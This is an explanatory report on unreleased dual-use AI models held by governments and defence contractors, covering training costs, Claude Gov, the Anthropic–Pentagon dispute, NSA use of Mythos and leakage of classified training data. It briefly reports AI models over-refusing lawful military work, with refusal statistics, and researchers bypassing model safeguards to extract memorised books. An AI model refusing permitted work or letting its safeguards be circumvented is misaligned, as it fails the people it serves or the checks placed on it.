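# Unreleased dual-use AI models built by governments and defence-linked developers, and how they could be detected

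## What an unreleased dual-use model is

An unreleased dual-use model is an artificial-intelligence model that the public cannot use and that serves both civilian and military purposes, or both defence and attack. Companies publicly announce some of these models and say what kind of customer may use them. Others may exist that only a small group of people know about. Intelligence services, armed forces and their contractors could use either kind for tasks ranging from sorting captured documents to breaking into computer networks. Commercial developers also have such models, because they use their newest systems internally before selling them.

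An unreleased model is one the public cannot use. It is restricted if its existence is public but only chosen organisations may use it, and undisclosed if its existence is not public. The frontier is the highest level of capability anyone has reached at a given time, and the public frontier is the highest level among publicly known models. Much of the argument about secret models is about how far apart these two frontiers are.

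### How developers make a model, and what it costs

A model like ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that runs them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. An open-weight model has weights that its developer has published for anyone to download.

Training sets those numbers in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of fragments of text and code, has it predict each next fragment, and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is rather bad at doing what people ask. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised set of data or tasks, such as good answers to customers' questions, radiology reports or army manuals. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training strengthens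 whatever led to high scores. This works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, coding and hacking, where it can check whether the model broke into a test machine. Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training", and running the finished model "inference".

All of this takes compute, or processing power, which is measured in chips or in total operations (FLOP). Chips differ a lot in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.2 million.

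*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the clearest account of the chip time used at each stage of development. It covers Olmo 3, a much smaller system that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI built in the open.

| Work on Olmo 3 | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Base model with 32 billion weights | 1,120,912 |
| Post-training it to follow instructions | 7,128 |
| Post-training it to reason at length | 96,561 |
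| Experiments and failed runs, for this model and a smaller one | 6,849,712 |

The base model in the table already includes one round of fine-tuning that both variants share. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, states that the reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100s, including nine days of post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, the full 56 days would cost $2.75 million.

So adapting a model costs a small fraction of making one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is another example. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that pretraining the base model V3 on 14.8 trillion fragments of text took about 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million. Turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost a further $294,000 on 512 chips, according to DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*, as reported in CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.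 The smaller figure excludes V3, as The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* points out, though headlines sometimes gave it as the total cost. The same article reports that outside estimates for V3 range from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers have since drawn more of their gains from post-training, so the ratio may well be less extreme for a 2026 frontier model.

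Experiments and failed runs took 82% of the compute that went into Olmo 3, as the last row of the table shows. The pattern also holds at commercial scale. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 (roughly $500 million out of $5 billion), and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. A newcomer who already knows what works could in principle skip much of the experimentation. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. A state that wanted to train its own model would have to pay for a research programme if it couldn't skip this work, but only for a single run if it could.

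Each stage of training needs different data and people. Pretraining needs a large part of the public internet, plus engineers who can keep thousands of chips working on a single job for weeks. Fine-tuning needs far less data, but a subject expert must write or check the examples. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that can be scored reliably and a lot of inference to generate attempts at them. For Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, generating attempts used 87% of the energy in the final post-training stages, and the attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. Morrison and colleagues observe that this is the same work for the hardware as serving a model to users.

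The cost of inference grows with the number of users. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference in the last five months of 2025. A state agency with a few thousand analysts would spend far less to serve them, although it could still use a lot of compute by running many copies of a model around the clock to search for software flaws.

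### Why the same skill serves both sides

Suppose a mail server reads a message's length from a number at the top of the message, then copies that many characters into a fixed space in memory without checking that they fit. Someone who studies the code notices the missing check, sends an overlong message to a test machine and watches the server crash. A defender and an attacker would do exactly the same work up to this point. The defender then adds one line of code and releases the fix, while the attacker refines the message until it gives them control of the machine instead of just crashing the server. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the people who could fix it don't know about it.

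A model that can do the first part of this job is dual-use, whatever its maker intended. Developers train public models to refuse the attacker's half and add filters, but the skill stays in the weights. In June 2026 the US government briefly put export controls on two models from Anthropic, another leading American developer, after a demonstration that users could get round such safeguards, according to *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration.

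### Four routes to an unreleased model

A state can train an unreleased dual-use model from scratch. It then pays for everything in the table above, and for a frontier model that cost is closer to OpenAI's than to Olmo's. The state does not depend on any company, and no company has to know about the model. The project is covert if the state hides it from other states or its own public.

It is much cheaper to start from a model that a company has already trained. A government version is a company's model adapted for a state customer through further training or changed safeguards. Anthropic announced a set of these in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). The company stated that the models refuse less often with classified material and are better with intelligence and defence documents, languages that matter to national security, and cybersecurity data. It published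 no scores. In a footnote about the non-public models that companies sell, Denain and Wu assume that a developer typically makes such a model by adding a little training to the same base as its public ones, or else that its largest models are public anyway. The cost figures make this a sensible assumption.

Companies also restrict access to their own models, whether or not a state customer is involved. They announce a model but open it only to selected users, typically organisations that defend computer networks. The America First Policy Institute describes this as a new middle ground between internal use and public release. For example, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5 and released Fable 5 to the public, a version with reduced capabilities in cyber, biology and AI research.

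The remaining route is internal use before release, which nearly every commercial model goes through. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The researchers expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first. Such a model is undisclosed until the company announces it. Companies delay release for ordinary reasons, such as testing the model, training it to refuse harmful requests and making it cheap enough to serve. OpenAI showed its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. It is harder to say how far ahead internal models are. One figure, an outside estimate rather than a company disclosure, comes from the America First Policy Institute, which puts them about two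 months ahead of the best public models as of early 2026.

Companies may never release some of their internal models. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data and reserves for its own engineers. The article argues that the better such tools become at research, the less reason a company has to sell them to competitors. Stix and colleagues make a similar forecast. Both forecasts are based on companies' incentives, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies use AI internally.

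These routes describe only where a model came from. A government version can be publicly known but restricted, like Claude Gov, or it can be undisclosed.

Running a public model inside secret software does not by itself create an unreleased model. The software can give the model files, let it operate other programs, check its output and make it try again, and the combination may do things that the model cannot do alone. A workable test is whether an outsider who built the same tools could get the same results from the public model. If so, the agency has no unreleased model. It does have one if its copy has had extra training or lacks safeguards that the public copy has. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which works on American nuclear weapons, announced that it was running o3, a model the public could already use, on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. It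 did not say whether its copy had extra training or fewer safeguards.

### What exactly is secret

"Secret model" can mean that a model's existence, its capabilities or its use is secret. People often confuse the three. Proof that a spy agency uses AI for a hidden purpose is little evidence that the model's existence or capabilities are secret, because the agency might have bought a commercially available model.

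At Los Alamos, the model and its abilities were public, and the laboratory named some broad subjects of research, such as how plutonium ages, but not the details. Claude Gov's existence is public, but its capabilities are described only in general terms and its uses are classified. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance as separate matters for disclosure, each with its own benefits and risks. A developer could reasonably publish one and withhold another.

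Hidden existence is the hardest of the three for an outsider to get past, because the outsider knows of no model to ask about. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI models in internal use, which governments and the public generally cannot see, with drugs, whose developers must file trial plans with the American regulator before testing begins. Outsiders have to rely on official statements, named sources, unnamed sources and inference, in roughly descending order of weight. Inference uses indicators, which are observable facts that are more likely if an undisclosed model exists than if it does not. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely they are. If a certain pattern of hiring would turn up in 60% of agencies with such a model and 30% of agencies without one, the ratio is two, and seeing the pattern should only slightly raise an observer's estimate of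 the probability that a model exists.

### A hard case

Suppose an intelligence agency downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on its own files. Does the resulting model count as an unreleased dual-use model, even though the original is public?

A defence-linked company has done nearly this publicly. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, took gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI had published, and trained it on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, over more than 40 runs. They wanted soldiers to be able to run the model on a laptop with no network connection. Army officers checked most of the test questions, and a former Army cyber specialist wrote the 142 on cyber operations from scratch. Across four military tests at three settings each, the small model beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 three times, lost twice and tied seven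 times. A tie doesn't necessarily mean the models performed equally well. On the cyber test at the middle setting, the small model's error rate was 39% higher than GPT-5's, but the result counted as a tie because the margin of uncertainty was wider than the gap. FitzGerald and colleagues disclosed the model's existence, its origin and their method, but they withheld the test questions, citing national security, and gave scores only relative to GPT-5's.

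An agency could withhold the rest as well. Nobody outside the agency could obtain its model's weights, so the model would be unreleased, and also undisclosed if the agency didn't reveal that it existed. By origin it is closest to a government version, except that the company that trained the original has no contract, no staff on the project and no way of knowing about it. The training needn't use a conspicuous amount of compute either. Olmo 3's instruction post-training, at 7,128 chip-hours, would take less than five days on 64 H100s, though the trial runs beforehand would add to that.

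The model's capabilities are only partly secret, since anyone can download the original and measure roughly what it could do before the agency trained it further. How much the agency then added depends on its method. FitzGerald and colleagues describe their own training as adding knowledge, and their results got worse when they tried adding synthetic examples of reasoning. A model trained this way might know more than any other about one agency's archive but remain well behind the best public models at everything else. Reinforcement learning on hacking tasks could give a different result, but the EdgeRunner experiment provides no evidence either way.

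If the agency leaves the weights and safeguards unchanged and only lets the model search the archive before it answers, it is using a public model inside secret tools, not an unreleased model. An outsider who saw only the finished intelligence reports would struggle to tell which of the two had produced them.

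## What is publicly known about government and defence models

Public knowledge of government models comes from company announcements, officials, leaks and documents disclosed under court orders or freedom-of-information laws. Much of the best evidence is American, because a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court in 2026 and revealed details that neither side would normally have published.

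### Company models on classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since November 2024 through the software contractor Palantir, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, the government version, in March 2025. Anthropic didn't announce Claude Gov until June, so it was probably undisclosed for about three months.

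The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed description of how Claude Gov differs from the commercial Claude. Most of the details come from Anthropic's filings, but the government did not contest them. The commercial Claude has three layers of protection: Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs software that monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and makes users agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software only records a risk score for each prompt. It can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

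Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was also looser than its commercial one. As of January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic has no technical way to enforce these bans and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model, so it may be unable to tell anyone else.

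The order also gives an example of why agencies want such versions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to fix the problem. Anthropic stated that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. Neither Anthropic nor the court indicates how much extra training Claude Gov received, so its looser safeguards are much better documented than any gain in skill.

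*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of official contract documents that the news site The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a deal worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon blacked out much of the text. The documents establish that the companies agreed to build military tools, but a prototype could be a public model with new software around it.

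One document in the set describes a changed model more directly, calling for OpenAI to supply a version with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation hours later. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but whether OpenAI supplied one is still in dispute.

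Reuters' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks* reported that in early 2026 Anthropic was still the only company whose models were available in classified settings. The Pentagon has since announced agreements for classified use with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, according to Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. Some of these companies mainly supply chips or computing services, so not every agreement implies a government version of a model.

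Government users don't necessarily get better tools than the public. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who uses GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The official said they could get as much done in 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home as in four hours on government systems, where they couldn't build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This is one person's impression of an unclassified platform, so it is only weak evidence about what an intelligence agency has on its secret networks. But it does show that a customer can have a frontier model and still get poor results because of the software around it.

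### Training on classified data

In all the classified uses made public so far, the models were given secret documents as input but were not trained on them. Training would change a model's weights, so it could later use information from the documents without being given them again.

MIT Technology Review, citing an unnamed US defence official, reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises the plan. A company would place a copy of its model in a data centre accredited for secret work and train it there. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with security clearances would see it only in rare cases. Before any such training, the Pentagon would test how well models performed with unclassified material such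 as commercial satellite images.

The new risk is that a model's weights don't separate information by clearance level. If one model is trained on several agencies' files and the whole department uses it, someone without the right clearance could get secret information by asking for it. Aalok Mehta, a former policy official at Google and OpenAI, raised this problem in the original article, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. An obvious remedy is to train a separate model for each clearance level. The state would then hold several unreleased models made from one public original, and the company could hardly sell any of them to the public, since their weights would contain classified information.

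No one has publicly confirmed that the training has begun. Vincent's September 2026 article calls the models on Pentagon systems "military-tuned", but this is the outlet's description and could refer to changed safeguards or to training on unclassified data. A single unnamed official is therefore the only public source for the plan, and its outcome is unknown.

### Cyber Command

US Cyber Command, which carries out the American military's operations in computer networks, has been fairly open about its AI plans. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, described them in an interview for Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The command received dedicated funding for AI programmes for the first time in 2026 and is spending it on trials of commercial AI and on infrastructure that lets operators swap one model for another, whoever made it. Novotny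 said the models could even include an open one from China.

Swapping models makes sense for an organisation that expects to buy them, because the best supplier may change within months. It would also be useful to an organisation with its own model, so it is only weak evidence that Cyber Command has none. Novotny also said that "if we train a model to go hack an entire country", the command would first account for hospitals and schools. He was explaining how military law would apply, and the remark isn't evidence that the command has trained such a model. He ruled out tools that act with no human involved.

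Less is certain about the most sensitive networks. Three unnamed people told Politico that General Joshua Rudd had set up a task force to put commercial models on these networks, and had announced it in an internal email. Rudd leads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* repeats their account. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and most of its technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center. Rudd reportedly set it up in response to a new generation of commercial models that could find software flaws faster than the best human hackers. If the account is right, the two organisations were hurrying to install commercial models for at least some of their work.

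### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute and the NSA's use of Mythos

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

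The California court's order sets out what happened next. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut out suppliers who could spy on or sabotage its systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

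The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon formalised the designation in early March under two laws. It cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, but required the company to keep providing it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 9 March Anthropic sued in California under one law and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, under the other.

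Despite this, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly had access to Anthropic's newest model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April and restricted it to about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities, naming only 12 of them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA was among the unnamed organisations, citing an unnamed source. Axios did not know what the NSA was doing with the model. Most other organisations with access were using it to search their own systems for flaws.

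The Financial Times later reported that the NSA was also using Mythos for offensive operations, and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays the report and adds that the ban had exempted the NSA's supply. The headline describes operations against China and Iran, but the text states only that the NSA could use Mythos to break into networks there. It is also unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. If they did adapt the model, the NSA may have a government version of Mythos that nobody has officially announced. This would be the clearest known case of a state having a model that Anthropic's other customers do not, but the evidence is a press report, and there is no measure of how much better the adapted model is.

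On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said General Rudd had told him that Mythos took only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". The remark spread online as proof of an attack on the NSA. The Economist's defence editor then wrote that an unnamed US official had told him Warner had misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* gives both accounts. In both, the NSA's red teams had used Mythos against government networks. The claims about how quickly and widely it succeeded depend on Warner's memory of a private briefing.

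The next day the government imposed its export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*. The official reason for the controls was that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed with a method that Amazon had reported to the Commerce Department. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses.

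Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5 as well, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Defense One. One of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. The government's own export order caused the loss, which suggests that the NSA did not control its supply of Mythos 5 for at least some of its work. An agency with the weights on its own machines and the right to keep running them would have been less likely to lose access.

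Relations improved within days, and on 21 June Trump said he no longer considered Amodei a threat to national security (IBTimes UK, *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*). The export controls did not last long, but there is no public account of whether the affected NSA analysts regained access to Mythos 5. The California court noted in its 27 August order that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts".

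That order went largely in Anthropic's favour. The court held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The court also found it undisputed that Anthropic had no hidden access to Claude once the model was running on a national security system. The government had given such access as a reason for calling Anthropic a risk, but later abandoned the claim.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law it applied covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system, whereas the law in the California case concerns an "adversary". The majority decided that the first law does not require malicious intent, but the dissenting judge thought it did. The majority also found that Anthropic's training methods could constrain military operations even if the company never touched the model again, according to Mondaq's *D.C.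 Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The judges pointed to Claude's earlier refusals at one agency and to Anthropic's objection that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The majority's reasoning is awkward for any state that buys its AI, because a company always has some influence over a model it trained, even when the weights sit on a military server with no outside connection. To remove that influence entirely, a state would have to train its own model from scratch. The ruling therefore describes a motive for states to build their own models, but this is far from evidence that any has done so.

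The Pentagon was meanwhile replacing Claude with other companies' models. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes such requests as generally unlikely to succeed but gives this one a better chance than most, because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling.

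### China

The Chinese security company 360, which the US Defense Department has listed as a Chinese military company since 2022, claims that its Tulongfeng system has found 3,432 software flaws. This total is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the flaws were new, how many an attacker could exploit and how many the software's makers had confirmed, because automated tools can produce long lists of trivial or duplicate findings. Anthropic also claims that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but part of the model's record has outside support. IBTimes UK reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

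Even if 360's count is right, the company may not have an unusually capable model. An open-weight model inside well-designed software could also produce good results. 360 also sells security products and gains commercially from looking like Anthropic's equal.

Chinese law lets the state benefit from such a system without owning it. Rules in force since September 2021 require companies to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. People who find flaws in someone else's product don't have this duty, but the rules encourage them to report to government platforms and bar them from giving unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A zero-day found by a private company's model can therefore reach the Chinese state before anyone has fixed it. The rules don't settle what officials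 then do with it.

The evidence about the Chinese armed forces mostly concerns open-weight models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions including the Academy of Military Science of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, into a military tool called ChatBIT and described the work in a published paper. In October 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen PLA procurement notices from that year mentioned DeepSeek's models. The paper and the notices are first-hand documents, but a procurement notice records what a military unit wanted to buy, and the unit may never have received a working system. A unit that did buy one could fine-tune it on secret data without leaving any further public trace.

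### Israel, France, Britain and Russia

Israel's Unit 8200, the military's signals-intelligence unit, is the best-documented case of an intelligence service training its own language model. Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in the Guardian in March 2025 that the unit had built a model using a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. They relied on unnamed sources who knew of the project and a public talk by a named former military intelligence technologist who said he had worked on it. Because these sources agree, it is fairly certain that the model exists. It was meant to understand spoken Arabic and answer questions about people under surveillance. Data that no company can get can make a model unusually good at these tasks, even if it is far behind commercial models at programming or finding software flaws.

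In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use models from Mistral AI, a French developer. The agreement doesn't establish that France has a model stronger than those Mistral sells. In Britain, the NSA's counterparts have said that they have access to Mythos, a restricted American model, through the government's AI Security Institute, according to Axios. Their statement doesn't indicate that Britain has an equivalent of its own.

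Public evidence is weakest for Russia, with little reliable information on whether it has an unreleased military language model. Russian agencies could run foreign open-weight models on their own machines, which would be hard to detect from outside, but this is an inference from what the technology allows.

### Whether any state has trained a frontier model

No public evidence shows that a state has trained a frontier model of its own. The documented models either started from a company's work or served a much narrower purpose.

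| Model | Who trained the original | What the state's version adds | How it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Anthropic | Fewer refusals and looser safeguards | Company statement and court record |
| Mythos at the NSA | Anthropic | Reported adaptation by Anthropic's engineers | Press reports citing unnamed sources, second-hand for the adaptation |
| Planned Pentagon models | AI companies | Training on classified data | One unnamed official |
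| ChatBIT | Meta | Fine-tuning for military use | Published paper |
| Unit 8200's Arabic model | Not clear from public accounts | Training on intercepted conversations | Unnamed sources and a named former official |

The table can include only models that somebody has revealed, so it is a biased sample. Claude Gov was in use for about three months before its maker announced it. But the company only had to modify an existing model, and it already had the staff and chips. A state that trained a frontier model from scratch would need to hide a much larger project, and probably for much longer.

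## The case for keeping government models secret

Officials rarely argue in public for a model whose existence they would have to hide, so outsiders have to piece the case together from officials' statements about government versions, restricted models and the companies that supply them. Six arguments come up, and most are reasons to control who can use a model, which a state can do without hiding that the model exists.

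### Classified data improves a model but can leak from it

A model trained on an intelligence agency's reports could learn the agency's abbreviations, its targets and the history of its cases, none of which a public model has seen. But training also puts some of the reports' content into the weights, and users may be able to extract it. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who calls this a Catch-22: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." If the agency gives the model too little, the model can't do its job.

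Amaya and McDonald (2025) conclude in *Securing Sensitive AI* that a model inherits the classification of its training data. They argue that an agency should lower that classification only in rare cases, after technical evidence and hostile testing have shown that the model no longer reveals the secret part of that data. They work for ECS, a contractor that sells this kind of testing to agencies.

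Training data can be recovered from models because they memorise some passages. When a passage recurs often in the training data, storing it nearly word for word helps the model predict it. Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens, or word fragments, of a 100-token string known to be in the training data and checking whether it produces the other 50 exactly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. These averages depend on the model and the test.

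Models can also reproduce much longer texts. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. With the best settings for each model, they extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on the other two. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less.

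Famous novels are among the easiest texts to extract from a model, because the internet is full of copies and quotations of them. An intelligence report may appear only once in an agency's files, although analysts do paste important passages from one report into the next. A spy who got a list of informants' names out of a model would also have no original to compare it with, and so couldn't be sure that the model hadn't made them up. Even researchers who have the original can be misled. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a test in which models reproduced text they had never trained on about as often as text they had, because they were copying from the prompt.

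This is only partly reassuring for the agency, because a foreign service can check a name by watching the person and doesn't need the exact wording of a report. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) warns that a fine-tuned model can paraphrase a confidential document without having memorised a sentence of it. Publishing the weights would be the riskiest kind of release, because anyone could then question the model without limits or filters and search the weights for traces of the training data.

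An agency can avoid most of this by not training on its files. It can instead use a retrieval system, in which software finds the relevant documents and gives them to an ordinary commercial model to answer from. The system can then delete the exchange. German reports that 14,000 teams in 27 US government agencies subscribe to one such product, Ask Sage. If retrieval works well enough, the agency doesn't need a special model, and the weights never contain its secrets.

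Bhatt and colleagues think retrieval complements fine-tuning but can't replace it. They cite earlier research in which fine-tuning gave models a better grasp of a specialised field, and add that a fine-tuned model is cheaper to run because it needs less background text with each question. All of them work for Microsoft, which sells a fine-tuning service built on their method. No one has published a measurement of how much classified data improves a model. The Decoder reported that the Pentagon's planned trials would begin with unclassified data.

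### Why compartments are harder than the internet

An agency can keep outsiders from querying a model with a single barrier, by running it on a network with no outside connection. But everyone who uses the model is inside that barrier, and they aren't all allowed to read the same files. Intelligence services divide their secrets into compartments and open each one only to people who need it for their work.

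Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, runs Unstructured, a company that prepares documents for retrieval systems. He told German that an Iraq analyst should not be reading reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. If every analyst used a model that contained all the agency's secrets, he said, "Compartmentalization goes out the window." Training a separate model for each clearance level wouldn't fix this, because two analysts with the same clearance can work in different compartments.

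Bhatt and colleagues propose a strict rule that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its training data. Suppose an agency has files on Iraq, China and logistics. Ann may read the Iraq and logistics files, Ben may read the China and logistics files, Carla may read everything, and Dev may read only the logistics files. If the agency trains a model on all the files, only Carla may use it. If it trains on the logistics files alone, all four may use the model, but the model learns nothing from the Iraq or China files. Only Ann and Carla could use a model trained on the Iraq and logistics files.

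A real agency has far more files and combinations of permissions. The rule can leave a model with very few users or none, and a separate model for every user would be much too expensive. Output filters don't solve this problem. They can detect patterns such as names or identity numbers, but they can't identify which training document an answer came from, so they can't check whether the user was allowed to read that document.

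Another approach is to train a separate add-on for each compartment and connect users only to the add-ons they have permission for. *SecureLLM* (2024) tried this on a narrow task, turning plain-language questions into database queries, because existing fine-tuning methods did very badly when a question drew on several compartments at once. The method is meant to work for other tasks too, but writing database queries is very different from writing an intelligence assessment. *Permit* (2026) argues that such fixed divisions work poorly as the number of roles and permission levels grows.

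The danger of leaks is a good reason not to publish a model trained on secrets, and perhaps a better reason not to build one large model for a whole agency. It is rarely a reason to hide that the model exists, unless the data collection is itself secret. For example, if an intelligence service announced a model trained on a region's intercepted phone calls, it would reveal to people there that it had been listening.

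### Commercial models refuse lawful work

The second argument is that a military can't rely on a tool that may refuse an order. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made this argument on a podcast in March 2026. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the operation. Anthropic called the question routine. Michael said he wondered what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened for the next fight like this one". The "any lawful use" clause is meant to stop companies from adding their own limits.

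Commercial models often refuse some military questions. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates et al., 2026), US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers would realistically ask and that a model might flag as unsafe. The researchers put these questions to 31 public models. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 39.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 4.2%, while one of Amazon's models refused 98.2%. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models.

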